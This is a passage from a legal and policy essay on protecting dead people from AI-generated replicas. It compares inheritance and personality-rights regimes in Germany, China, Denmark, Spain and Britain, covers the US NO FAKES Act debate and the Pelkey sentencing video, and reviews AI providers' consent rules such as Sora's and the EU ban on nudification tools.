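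The rest of the phrase suggests the opposite reading. An event is normally over by the time anybody imitates it, so "existing" can hardly mean "present now" when it applies to events, and "real", as opposed to "invented", makes more sense. Other language versions of EU law, which have equal force, support this. The German text uses *wirklichen*, which means real, and the English translation of the Danish ministry's draft, which quotes the definition, has "actual persons". On this reading, a convincing video of Marlene Dietrich is a deepfake, while one of Sherlock Holmes is not. This is probably the better reading, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Guidelines from the European Commission would carry weight but would not bind the court.

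The answer matters less for the dead than one might expect, because Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires labelling. An advertiser who labels a dead woman's replica has complied with it, even if nobody agreed to the replica.

### Personality rights that survive in Germany and China

German courts have protected the dead for more than half a century. The leading case concerned *Mephisto*, a novel by Klaus Mann with a central character modelled on the actor Gustaf Gründgens. After Gründgens died, his adopted son sued to stop the novel's publication. In 1971 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled against the publisher, holding that the state's duty to protect human dignity does not end at death, although the need for protection fades as the memory of the person fades.

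In 1999 Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that the commercial side of the personality right passes to the heirs, who can claim damages. Marlene Dietrich's daughter had sued a producer who licensed her mother's name and picture for merchandise connected with a musical about Dietrich's life. The ruling brings German law closer to the American model, but heirs must exercise the right in line with the dead person's express or presumed wishes, a condition the American statutes lack. If James Dean had been German and had left a letter refusing to appear in any film after his death, his family could not properly have licensed the replica.

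The commercial right is also much shorter than California's 70 years. In 2006 the same court limited it to ten years after death, following an older statute that requires relatives' consent to publish a dead person's picture during that period. Protection against serious attacks on the dead person's dignity can last longer.

China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, lets close relatives sue on a dead person's behalf without owning that person's rights. Article 992 bars anyone from waiving, transferring or inheriting a personality right. Under Article 994, however, the spouse, children and parents can sue when someone infringes a dead person's name, likeness, reputation or privacy, and other close relatives can do so if none of them is alive. The code also expressly forbids using information technology to forge a person's likeness, and it extends the protection of likeness to voices.

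In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court applied these rules to an AI replica of a living person's voice. A voice actress had recorded audiobooks, and a company that held the recordings let another company train a synthetic voice on them. The synthetic voice then went on sale. The court held that her right covered it because listeners could recognise her in it, and that owning the recordings did not give anyone permission to clone her voice. It awarded her 250,000 yuan. The same reasoning would seem to apply if an actress had died and her children sued under Article 994, since they would be relying on the same protection of her voice.

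### Denmark's bill

Denmark is trying to put a right of this kind into its Copyright Act. The Danish Ministry of Culture published an agreement between the governing parties and six others in June 2025, and a draft followed. The European Commission commented on the draft in February 2026, according to IP Helpdesk (2026), an EU advice service on intellectual property. Two expected starting dates, 31 March and 1 July, passed without a law. In the last step reported, on 8 October, the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, presented a bill to parliament and said she hoped it would take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Somebody had turned a photograph from Stampe's own profile into a video in which she appeared to speak.

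Denmark's bill would forbid sharing realistic digital imitations of anyone's appearance or voice without their consent. Satire, parody and political criticism would remain lawful unless they amount to misinformation that seriously endangers others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026).

Section 73a of the ministry's earlier draft sets out how such a ban would work. It protects every natural person, famous or not and foreigners included, until 50 years after the year of death. Consent has to be voluntary, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person can withdraw it for future publication at any time. Whoever publishes an imitation has to prove that the person imitated consented. The section covers only publication, so a widower may keep an avatar of his wife at home. A court can order the removal of an unlawful imitation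 and award compensation, but the section carries no criminal penalty.

The draft bans only "realistic" imitations, which its notes explain as those likely to be confused with the real person. Discreet elf ears might not take a video outside the ban, but neon green skin and pink eyes probably would. A clear statement that the video is artificial would also tend to take it outside. That is a serious weakness if the rule is meant to protect dignity, because a labelled video can still show somebody's dead mother making a speech she never made. Danish marketing law might stop an advertiser from using such a video, but a labelled, non-commercial one could stay online. Under the American NO FAKES bill, a label is no defence.

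The draft is also unclear about who can agree to a replica after the person dies. Section 73a requires the consent of "the person being imitated" and names nobody to give it in her place. Taken literally, it bans everyone, including a dead person's children, from publishing a realistic replica of her for 50 years unless she agreed to it while alive. Courts might prefer to let relatives decide. The ministry justifies the 50 years by the offence a replica may cause to survivors and the damage it may do to the historical record, and the first reason does not apply if the survivors want the replica.

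There is no such doubt for performers. A separate section protects their artistic performances against imitation for the same 50 years, and the copyright rules on inheritance and collective licensing apply to it. A dead singer's estate would therefore decide on imitations of her singing, much as the supporters of heirs' ownership want, although the right to her face would remain personal to her.

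Critics have objected to this mixture. According to a question recorded in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* (2025), a set of Danish parliamentary papers, the copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz argues that Denmark has chosen the wrong legal framework, because copyright exists to help people share and license works, while the bill is supposed to stop sharing. The draft partly answers this by keeping the general right out of collective licensing, on the grounds that a person's characteristics are so close to her personality. Karttunen (2026), in *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes*, describes the plan as introducing personality rights by way of copyright law. Still, the draft lets people transfer the right to use an imitation by agreement, which gives Hugenholtz's objection some support. Another question in Folketinget's records reports the think tank Justitia's concern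 that Danish law has no clear definition of "misinformation", so satirists may not know where the exception ends. Stampe conceded that the line would be hard to draw and left it to the courts.

### The gap in Britain

Britain's data-protection statute covers only living people, and English courts have never recognised a general right to one's own image. The families of Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey therefore had no data-protection claim over the chatbots that imitated their daughters.

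On 30 November 2026 Equity, the British performers' union, released an open letter asking the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, for "personality rights" over people's appearance, voice, mannerisms and movement. Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and Judi Dench signed it, and *Cate Blanchett, Kate Winslet Urge UK Government to Combat AI Deepfakes* (Bryant, 2026) puts the number of signatories at more than 6,000. *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (Inquisitr, 2026) reports that the actors want the rights to cover politicians and the general public too. The letter's claim that there are "no protections in place" goes too far, since a living Briton can use her data rights against a company that processes her picture. The claim is much closer to the truth for the dead, but a right to object to replicas would help them only if Parliament also decided who may object on their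 behalf.

### The schoolteacher's daughter again

The schoolteacher died on 1 June 2026, and a company now uses a replica of her to recommend sleeping pills. Her daughter's legal position varies considerably by country.

| Law | What the daughter can do | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | refuse consent to the use of her mother's picture | June 2036, longer for a serious attack on dignity |
| Spain, image law | sue if the advertisement harms her mother's dignity or memory | her own death |
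| France, Italy and Spain, data law | demand that the company stop using her mother's data or delete them | no fixed date |
| China | sue over the forged likeness | her own death |
| Denmark, if parliament adopts the draft's rules | perhaps sue, if a court lets her act and the video has no clear label | end of 2076 |
| Britain | nothing under data-protection law | – |

The film actor's daughter would have the same claims, plus the Danish right over his performances. As supporters of the dignity view promise, neither daughter would have to show that anyone had ever paid for her parent's face.

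Kanatá explains in *Digital replicas of the dead* that the right to one's image ends at death in Spain, and survivors can act only to defend the person's dignity or memory. When the Dalí Foundation sued over the commercial use of the painter's image, Spain's Supreme Court ruled against it in 2016. Dalí's will had not named the foundation for this purpose, and its complaint was about money. By the same logic, a stranger could lawfully make a fortune from a tasteful, flattering replica of the schoolteacher. To stop it, her daughter would have to argue that using a dead woman's face to sell pills is degrading in itself. Many people would agree, but a judge deciding only whether the video insulted her mother might not.

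### Whether a right that nobody can exercise protects anyone

All but one of the daughter's possible claims depend on the teacher having a surviving close relative. If the teacher had died without one, nobody in Germany or China could sue for her, and a sceptic could fairly say that her right had no practical effect. The sceptic might add that heirs who can make money from a likeness at least have a reason to monitor its use.

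Supporters can answer that someone other than the holder of a right can enforce it. The exception in the table is Spain, where the state can defend a dead person's memory if she named nobody and left no close relatives. Data-protection regulators can open investigations without a complaint, as the Canadian Privacy Commissioner did over the sexualised images that Grok produced, so none of the women and children in those pictures had to come forward. Article 80 of the GDPR goes further and allows member states to let non-profit bodies bring complaints without a mandate from anyone affected. A country could extend that power to cover the dead in its own law. Denmark's draft instead works mainly by making unauthorised imitations illegal content, which the EU's Digital Services Act obliges platforms to deal with once they know of it. Anybody may report illegal content, so a former pupil who saw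 the sleeping-pill video could report it.

A consent rule also has some effect when nobody is there to object on the person's behalf. A film studio's lawyers will not approve a replica that the law forbids, even of a man with no family, because insurers and distributors ask whether it is legal. An anonymous user who trains a model add-on at home faces no such check.

The main limit of these answers is enforcement. In the Canadian case, the regulator could not quickly secure compliance despite a public scandal and an enormous number of images. The prospects are worse for one dead teacher whose replica a few hundred people have seen, particularly under the Danish draft, which provides neither a fine nor a regulator for the general right. If no platform takes the video down, somebody has to go to court, and the draft does not settle who may do so.

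## The view that only specific harms should be banned

Heirs' ownership and personality rights both start from a general rule that nobody may publish a realistic imitation of a person without permission. Civil-liberties groups and some scholars reject that rule. They want the law to punish fraud, sexual images and deception, and to allow other imitations, whether or not the person shown is alive to agree.

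Supporters of this view point out that much ordinary work depicts people who never consented. Biographers publish books that the family hates, and actors in television dramas put on make-up to play dead prime ministers and speak invented lines. On this view, a computer-generated prime minister is essentially the same as an actor playing him, so the new technique is no reason to give his grandchildren a veto. The veto would also be most useful to families with something to hide. For example, the children of a governor who covered up a mining disaster would license his replica to a flattering film and refuse it to a critical one.

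Another advantage of this view is that nobody has to act in the name of people who cannot speak up. If a company uses the dead schoolteacher's face to recommend sleeping pills, a consumer-protection agency can pursue it for misleading buyers, even if she left no relatives. A fraudster who opens a bank account with a missing man's face has defrauded the bank, so the police do not need a complaint from the missing man.

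### Falsehood and the First Amendment

In the United States the argument is also constitutional. The First Amendment limits private lawsuits as well as criminal laws, because a court orders the speaker to pay. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having won a military medal. Most of the justices agreed that falsehood alone does not remove constitutional protection. The lies that governments may punish usually involve something more, such as fraud, perjury or damage to someone's reputation. In 2024 a federal judge relied on the First Amendment to block most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes, which had been challenged by a man who made a parody campaign video with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris.

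*The First Amendment and the Right(s) of Publicity* (2020), by the law professors Robert Post and Jennifer Rothman, argues that courts have confused the law by treating four interests as one right. A person may want to protect the value of a performance, the commercial value of her identity, her dignity, or her control over how others portray her. How far the law may restrict speech depends on which interest is at stake and on the kind of speech, since advertisements and merchandise get less free-speech protection than films, books and news. The performance interest can be strong. In 1977 the Supreme Court let a human cannonball sue a television station that had broadcast his entire act, which lasted about 15 seconds. The interest in control is the weakest, because nobody has a general right to decide what others say about her in public debate.

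This analysis makes the NO FAKES Act harder to defend. A plaintiff would not have to show that a replica displaced a performance, cost anyone money or degraded anybody. Knowingly publishing it without authorisation would be enough. In a film or a news report, the bill therefore mostly protects people's control over their likeness, or their heirs' control after they die. The estate of a singer whose replica gives a new concert could point to a stronger interest than control, while the schoolteacher's daughter would rely mainly on dignity.

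Bigman, in *Publicity Rights Are Expanding in the Shadow of the First Amendment*, thinks the exceptions in the state and federal texts are probably enough to keep courts from striking such laws down entirely, and that judges will then have to decide whether particular replicas are protected. He finds the federal exceptions narrower than New York's, which cover works of "political or newsworthy value" and most portrayals of a dead performer as himself.

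### The objections to the NO FAKES Act

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) accepts that replicas can do harm, and its *NO FAKES Act One Pager* (2025) gives the examples of a false product endorsement and a fabricated scene of misconduct. But EFF thinks existing law deals with many such cases and that Congress should only fill the gaps. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025) made the same request in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee and warned that the bill would "run roughshod over fair use". The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) goes further and argues that the First Amendment fully protects almost all the replicas the bill covers.

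Senator Ted Cruz, who blocked the bill's quick passage in September, also objected on free-speech grounds. He has backed a narrow ban, as sponsor of the 2025 federal law that requires platforms to remove nonconsensual sexual images. The bill's sponsors respond that its exclusions rest on "recognized First Amendment protections", in the words of Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. The text the committee reported in June 2026 supports some of the critics' objections and weakens others.

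FIRE complains that a news programme is exempt only if the replica is the subject of the report or materially relevant to it. The condition remains, but it would seldom matter. For example, a reporter who reconstructs a murdered woman's last phone call in a story about the murder would easily meet it.

**Satire.** The bill exempts uses "consistent with the public interest in bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody". Inserra (2026), in *NO FAKES, Real Censorship*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, objects to "bona fide" and "consistent with the public interest", which could leave a judge to decide whether a joke is sincere and worthwhile. In 1988 the Supreme Court protected a magazine's crude parody about the preacher Jerry Falwell and his mother, which many judges would have considered neither sincere nor worthwhile. The sponsors could reply that "the public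 interest" means the public's interest in satire generally, which is the more natural reading. A television network's lawyers would probably rely on that reading, but someone who made a joke on her phone would be more likely to delete the joke.

The bill exempts a replica that shows a person as himself in a documentary, historical or biographical way, "including some degree of fictionalization". The exemption does not apply if the replica gives the false impression that the work is an authentic recording in which the person took part. For example, a film-maker might recreate a dead senator's private phone call from witnesses' accounts. If the scene looks like archive footage and nothing in the film corrects that impression, his heirs can sue.

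A caption should help her show that viewers were not misled, which would keep her film within the exclusion. The bill denies a defence to anyone who merely labels a replica as AI-generated or unauthorised, but she would be using the caption as evidence rather than as a defence. The drafters could have ruled out such evidence, as they did in the provision on coincidental resemblance, where a disclaimer "shall not constitute evidence", but they wrote nothing similar about documentaries.

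The exclusion gives less protection to biographical films with music. It does not cover a replica of a dead singer's voice in a song on the soundtrack unless the First Amendment protects the use, and the First Amendment would protect that use even without the exclusion.

The label rule applies fully to replicas outside the exclusions, such as a new pop song in a dead singer's voice that the producer openly describes as AI-made. Supporters of narrow bans see no harm there, because nobody is deceived. Supporters of the bill answer that listeners may still choose the replica over the singer's own recordings, and that her family may be just as upset by it. Much of the dispute is over whether deception is the main thing wrong with a replica.

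**Removal.** EFF also objects that companies would delete lawful speech to avoid liability. It signed a coalition letter warning of a "heckler's veto", and Trendacosta (2026), in *Tell Congress*, argues that the penalties for bad-faith removal requests are too weak to deter a malicious sender. The same post claims that platforms would have to filter for anything that might be a replica. That overstates the text, which requires platforms to remove later copies matching the digital fingerprint of an item already reported but otherwise disclaims any duty to monitor.

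In a second post, EFF complains that the bill does not protect a platform's own judgment, which is partly right. A platform that has registered a contact for notices and reasonably believes that a video is not a digital replica would owe only actual damages if it is wrong. The bill has no similar provision for a platform that recognises a replica but reasonably takes it for satire. That platform can leave the video up and risk a large award, or take it down and owe nothing.

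Getting a video restored is also harder than getting it removed. The person who complains can sign electronically, but the person who posted the video must sign by hand in front of a notary, supply an address, swear under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The platform then waits at least 14 days before restoring the video. An anonymous satirist would have to give her name and address to the family she had mocked. If the person who complained knowingly misdescribed the video, or never considered in good faith whether an exclusion applied, they owe at least $25,000, but the satirist has to sue to collect it, and they owe nothing for an honest mistake.

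### Christopher Pelkey's video

Mourners also make replicas of people who never agreed to them. In 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in Arizona, and in 2025 a jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. *‘Digital resurrection’ leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O’Grady, 2026) reports that Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, feared the judge would know her brother only from autopsy photographs and footage of the shooting. Her family made an AI avatar of him from family photographs and a YouTube video, and she wrote its script.

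Ten people spoke for Pelkey at the sentencing, and the video came last, according to WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot*. The avatar first introduced itself as a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI". It later addressed Horcasitas and said it believed in forgiveness "and in God who forgives". Judge Todd Lang said he loved the video, and that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" of Horcasitas matched the character he had heard about that day. He then imposed the maximum sentence of ten and a half years. Prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven.

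On 30 September 2026 a three-judge panel of the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction and threw out the sentence. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) gives the fullest account of the ruling. Horcasitas had not objected at the hearing, so he had to meet the demanding standard of fundamental error. The state argued that the video was reliable because Wales was close to her brother and because it was consistent with something he had written, which another brother read out in court. The panel disagreed, contrasting the video with photographs of a murdered police officer's children at his grave, which Arizona's Supreme Court had considered in 2013. The photographs recorded a real event, whereas the video showed what Wales imagined her brother would say and passed it off as his own voice. The avatar had called itself a "true representation" of Pelkey,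 and the judges wrote that "No disclaimer could cure that error."

Wales later said that she had deliberately not scripted the avatar to forgive Horcasitas, because she did not know whether her brother would have done so. Lang heard forgiveness anyway. He also remarked that he had not heard Pelkey ask for the maximum sentence. Wales wanted the maximum herself, but she had left out any request for a particular term because she did not know whether her brother would have made one. This is a problem for the view that labels prevent deception, because Lang knew that he was watching an AI video made by Pelkey's family and still drew conclusions about what Pelkey felt.

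The ruling itself, however, fits the narrow view well. The panel objected to one use of the video, at a sentencing hearing. It did not hold that Wales had wronged her brother or that she needed anyone's permission to make the video. The family can keep it, and Wales can read the same words aloud at the new hearing, which had not been scheduled as of early October. In *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026), she said that only "the delivery method" would change, not her brother's sentiment.

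A general consent rule would treat Pelkey's sister differently. If Pelkey left no spouse or children, the right under the NO FAKES Act would ordinarily have passed to his parents, and she might have needed their signature to put the video online, unless the video counted as biographical. The Danish draft, read literally, would have barred the whole family from publishing it.

### How bereaved people use replicas

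The Pelkey video was a public performance, but most mourners who use replicas talk to them in private. In *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China, aged 17 to 40, who had talked to a deadbot for at least a month. Most had lost a parent, grandparent or other relative, and one had made a bot of a celebrity she admired. Seventeen used Doubao, a general-purpose assistant, so a law aimed at specialised "digital afterlife" companies would not have covered their use.

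Users shaped their bots heavily. One left out anything that might shame her grandmother. Another corrected her bot when it did not sound like her father, and said she was gradually forgetting how stern he had been because she did not want him to be like that. Many found the conversations comforting. A woman who had once thought her suffering grandmother might be better off dead felt the bot was forgiving her, although she knew it was not real. But when one user showed her bot an old photograph, it replied with a detailed story about her grandmother and a scarf on a windy day, and she could not tell whether she had forgotten the incident or the software had invented it.

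In a second study, *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked 16 bereaved adults, aged 22 to 50, to try two text chatbots for about 20 minutes each, in random order. One wrote in the first person as the dead relative or friend, and the other described that person in the third person. A researcher the participants had met generated the replies with GPT-4 and checked them before sending them. Participants mostly found the first-person version closer and more believable, though one preferred the other because it felt "less like impersonating". Several called even the third-person chatbot "grandma" or "grandpa". They cared more about whether a phrase sounded right than whether a fact was correct, and for one man a single wrong greeting spoiled the illusion. Many worried about people becoming dependent on the chatbots, though usually about others rather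 than themselves.

These findings make a blanket ban on private replicas hard to defend, but they cannot show whether replicas help or harm mourners over time. Li and Lan recruited interviewees on social media and took only people who had used a deadbot for at least a month, so their sample excludes people who tried one, were horrified and stopped. Manning and colleagues observed each person for a single session, in which a researcher could stop harmful replies and participants waited 60 to 90 seconds between messages. Neither team compared users with similar mourners who had no replica, or measured grief before and after. Hatherley, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Postmortem Avatars in Grief Therapy*, argue that therapists might one day use such avatars much as they now ask patients to speak to an empty chair, but they also say that the evidence does not yet establish safety or benefit.

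The studies also leave out anyone who might have objected, including the dead person and relatives who did not want the bot. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) quotes one Character.AI user who compares making a bot of a dead relative to talking at a grave, and another who is disgusted by a bot of a dead child.

Mourning is a weaker argument against the NO FAKES Act than satire is. The bill does not restrict private avatars, and it covers only voices and visual likenesses, so a text chatbot with no picture falls outside it. But a company that sells a tool designed to imitate one particular person could be liable if the heirs had not agreed. Someone mourning a friend or a teacher, as two of Li and Lan's interviewees were, would need the heirs' consent only to share a realistic video or voice, unless an exclusion applied.

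### Replicas that no specific ban reaches

Opponents reply that a list of specific harms omits much of what hurts families most. The TikTok videos in which missing children narrate their own deaths are not sexual. The videos need not deceive anyone, since many viewers must realise that the child did not record them, and the creators are not obtaining money by fraud. A labelled video of the dead schoolteacher insulting her former pupils would be lawful for the same reasons. The chatbot that used Jennifer Crecente's name and yearbook photograph would probably be lawful too.

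Defamation law, which covers false and damaging claims, does not solve this problem, because in both Britain and the United States it generally protects only the living. The schoolteacher's daughter could try to claim for her own distress, but American courts make such claims very hard to win. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the father of a dead Marine had won damages from a church group that picketed near his son's funeral with signs thanking God for dead soldiers. An appeals court reversed the award, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal because the signs concerned public issues. The daughter would have a stronger case against a video that torments one private family and concerns nothing of public interest, but she would still have to persuade a court that it was outrageous.

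Supporters of narrow bans could also forbid replicas that knowingly degrade a dead or missing person. That would answer the objection more directly than giving every family an exclusive right, and it would match the dignity interest that Post and Rothman identify. American law already gives some weight to survivors' feelings. In 2004 the Supreme Court let the government withhold photographs of a dead White House lawyer because his family had a privacy interest in them. That case concerned government records, though, and gave relatives no right to sue a publisher.

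A ban on "degrading" replicas would also bring back the problem with the bill's satire clause, because satire is often meant to degrade. The Falwell parody was cruel, and the Supreme Court protected it partly because "outrageousness" was too subjective a test for political speech. Drafters could limit the ban to private individuals, which would protect the schoolteacher and the missing child but not the governor. They would then have to decide whether a murder victim whose case was widely reported still counts as private.

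## The view that AI providers should refuse real people unless they have opted in

Supporters of refusal by default want AI providers, the companies that run image, video and voice generators, to decline to imitate any real person who has not agreed beforehand, even where no law requires this. Providers would then act before a replica exists, whereas heirs, regulators and prosecutors usually act after somebody has published one.

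### The case for refusal by default

Under an opt-out rule, a living actor has to take the trouble to send in a request. A girl who died at six cannot send one, and neither can a man with advanced dementia who has lost touch with his family. The rule does not protect them unless someone else opts out for them.

The provider is also well placed to step in. The dead schoolteacher may have left no relatives, and a regulator may never hear of her. But if the company that wants a video of her recommending sleeping pills uses a commercial generator, the provider receives her photograph and the request before the video exists. It can refuse without anyone having to see the advertisement, recognise her and work out where to complain.

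Requiring people to opt in would also take less work overall, because a provider can build one check for all its users, whereas each family would otherwise have to search every service for as long as it wanted to protect the person's likeness. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article from the University of Miami's law review, criticises OpenAI for leaving individuals and estates to "scour the internet for likeness misuse". The article concerns Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which is the best test so far of what happens when a provider asks some people for permission and not others.

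### Sora's first month

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 with an app that generated realistic ten-second videos from users' typed descriptions and let users share them in a feed. Living people had to opt in to being depicted. Users who wanted to appear in videos recorded themselves speaking and from several angles (Michigan Public, 2025), then chose who could use the result. They could withdraw permission at any time and see every video that included them, even other users' unpublished drafts. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) states, "Only you decide who can use your characters," using the company's later name for these recorded likenesses. OpenAI also committed to blocking depictions of public figures who had not opted in.

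These rules did not mention the dead, and an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company allowed videos of historical figures, according to Android Authority. Users made videos of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy and Kurt Cobain, and of Stephen Hawking doing tricks in his wheelchair. The safeguard against imitating musicians covered only "living artists".

On 7 October Zelda Williams, whose father Robin Williams died in 2014, asked people to stop sending her AI videos of him and wrote that they were "NOT what he'd want". The comedian George Carlin's daughter said she received emails every day about such videos of her father. OpenAI responded that there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but that representatives of "recently deceased" public figures could ask it to exclude them. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage*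 (2025) notes that the company did not explain how recent a death had to be.

Martin Luther King Jr. died in 1968, so he probably would not have qualified for OpenAI's original opt-out, which covered only the recently deceased. Users had made videos of him stumbling through a speech, wrestling Malcolm X and making monkey noises during "I Have a Dream". Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* reports that OpenAI paused all videos of him on 16 October at the request of King, Inc., the company that manages his estate. In a joint statement with the estate, OpenAI accepted that public figures or their families should have the final say over their likeness, and it extended the opt-out to the estates of historical figures generally. King's daughter Bernice did not accept the free-speech argument for many of the videos, which she called "foolishness".

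The opt-in for living people did not always work either. The actor Bryan Cranston appeared in Sora videos without his consent, and on 20 October OpenAI announced stronger guardrails and promised to respond "expeditiously" to complaints, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025).

Free speech does not explain where OpenAI drew the line. If it is a reason to allow a video of a dead comedian, it is a better reason to allow satire of a serving president, yet the launch rules blocked living politicians who had not opted in. The rules allowed videos of the dead unless someone objected on their behalf. This was the wrong way round, because it gave the stronger protection to people who could object for themselves.

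### Who could use the opt-out

King's family was unusually well prepared to object. His estate is a company, and Bernice King is a lawyer who runs the King Center, the nonprofit her mother founded. Other families had only a daughter's social media account to object through. Even professionals found the process hard. The A.V. Club's *You can't make "disrespectful" videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in Sora* reports that an anonymous Hollywood agency executive said OpenAI had no formal procedure for opting out and that attempts were "slow and cumbersome".

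Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*, found it unclear whom OpenAI counted as a public or historical figure, and whether each family had to make its own request. OpenAI invited requests from "authorized representatives or estate owners". Many dead people, including some famous ones, have neither, because nobody opens a formal estate for someone who left little money. A child's parents may never have needed a document proving that they speak for her.

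The families also had less information than living users. A user who had recorded herself could look through every video in which she appeared, while Zelda Williams learned about the videos of her father because strangers sent them to her. A request to OpenAI did not affect other companies' generators, and Meta had released a similar product shortly before, so a family would have had to make a separate request to each provider.

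### The rules of March 2026 and the end of the app

OpenAI published revised rules on 23 March 2026 in *Creating with Sora safely*. Users could upload photographs of family and friends and turn them into videos "after attesting that they have consent from people featured". OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos than to those of recorded characters, and stricter ones still if the photograph included a child. It also watermarked every such video that a user shared.

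Letting uploaders attest to another person's consent is a weaker kind of opt-in, because the provider takes their word for it. A nephew who uploads a picture of his aunt, who has severe dementia, can attest to her consent without asking her, and she would not find out. The rules let people see videos made with their own recorded characters, but people who appeared only in another user's photograph could not see the videos made from it. If the person in the picture is dead, the statement cannot be true unless they agreed while alive, but a company making the sleeping-pill advertisement would presumably attest to it anyway.

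The next day OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. It wanted to use its staff and computing power elsewhere, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), and it also dropped plans for video generation in ChatGPT. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) reports that a $1 billion deal with Disney ended too. The app closed on 26 April, and the interface that let other companies' software use Sora was due to close on 24 September.

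Closing an app does not remove the videos people have already downloaded. OpenAI had advertised internal search tools that could trace a video back to Sora, which would help a family find out where a clip came from. But OpenAI told users in *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* that it would permanently delete the data associated with their use. A family that finds a clip next year may therefore have no way to learn who made it.

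### What providers ask for before imitating someone

OpenAI has not been consistent, and other services have made different choices. When OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, it allowed pictures of adult public figures unless they opted out. Around the same time, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning services. Four, including ElevenLabs, let its testers clone a voice from public recordings and had no technical check that the speaker had agreed. ElevenLabs had also licensed the voices of dead stars, such as Judy Garland and James Dean, from their estates for its reading app.

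| Service and date | What the provider requires | Effect for a dead person |
|---|---|---|
| Sora, recorded characters, 2025 | the person records her own face and voice | nobody can enrol her |
| Sora, historical figures, October 2025 | nothing, but an estate may object | depends on having an estate that asks |
| Sora, uploaded photographs, March 2026 | the uploader attests that the people shown consent | depends on the uploader's honesty |
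| ChatGPT images, public figures, March 2025 | nothing, but the person may opt out | she cannot opt out herself |
| Grok on X, December 2025 | nothing, as X holds users responsible | none |
| Four voice-cloning services, 2025 | at most, the uploader confirms a right to the voice | depends on the uploader's honesty |
| ElevenLabs' celebrity voices, 2024 | a licence from the estate | heirs decide |

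Only the first rule gives the dead the protection that supporters of refusal by default want, and it does so by accident, because dead people cannot sit in front of a camera. It would also exclude a man who wanted his grandchildren to have a replica of him but died before recording one. A provider could instead accept a signed statement or the agreement of relatives, but it would then have to decide whose agreement counts.

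Children have received less attention as people depicted than as users. OpenAI's launch rules for teenagers covered what they saw in the feed, who could message them and how parents could supervise them. The March 2026 rules mention children in uploaded pictures, but they provide only for stricter moderation and don't specify who may consent for a child.

### Laws aimed at the tools

Providers can change voluntary rules whenever they like, so some legislators have started to regulate the tools. The European Union has gone furthest, though only for sexual material. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, adds two prohibitions to the AI Act. They took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

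One prohibition covers AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity. Such material is lawful only with the person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

A provider breaks the rules if it offers a system intended for this purpose. It also breaks them if it offers, without reasonable and adequate safeguards, a system designed for something else that users can foreseeably and repeatedly use to produce such material "without requiring significant technical modification". The second test matters most for general tools such as Grok. The regulation's preamble lists possible safeguards, including refusal training, filters and procedures for handling reports. The provider of a system meant to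 make nude images of real people must also be able to collect and prove their consent.

This law requires providers to refuse by default for one kind of replica. The preamble allows an exception for adults who cannot consent, such as an unconscious patient, but only for medical diagnosis and treatment. It does not settle whether a dead person is still a "natural person". If they are, no provider may lawfully generate a nude image of them, since only the person depicted can consent and they no longer can.

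The prohibition on using such a system applies only to "deployers". The AI Act's definition of a deployer, reproduced on the EU AI Act's *Article 5* page, excludes personal, non-professional activity. A boy who makes a nude image of a classmate at home therefore does not break this rule, though he may well commit a crime under national law.

Enforcement has started slowly. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ apps but still online* (2026) reports research for Green members of the European Parliament, which found nine of the ten leading "nudification" sites still online on the afternoon the ban began. The ten sites received more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The only site that had apparently gone was governed by Estonian law. One day is too short to judge the ban, but fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover may not deter operators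 with no staff or money in Europe. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they stop such tools from spreading. Going through these companies is probably a quicker way to reach foreign sites, because users find many of them through app stores and advertisements.

Britain uses criminal law against child abuse images. The Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in February 2025, proposed up to five years in prison for making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted to create them. Because the offence includes possession, police could act against a man who had trained an add-on on his own computer and never shown it to anyone, even though no provider could have stopped him by refusing requests.

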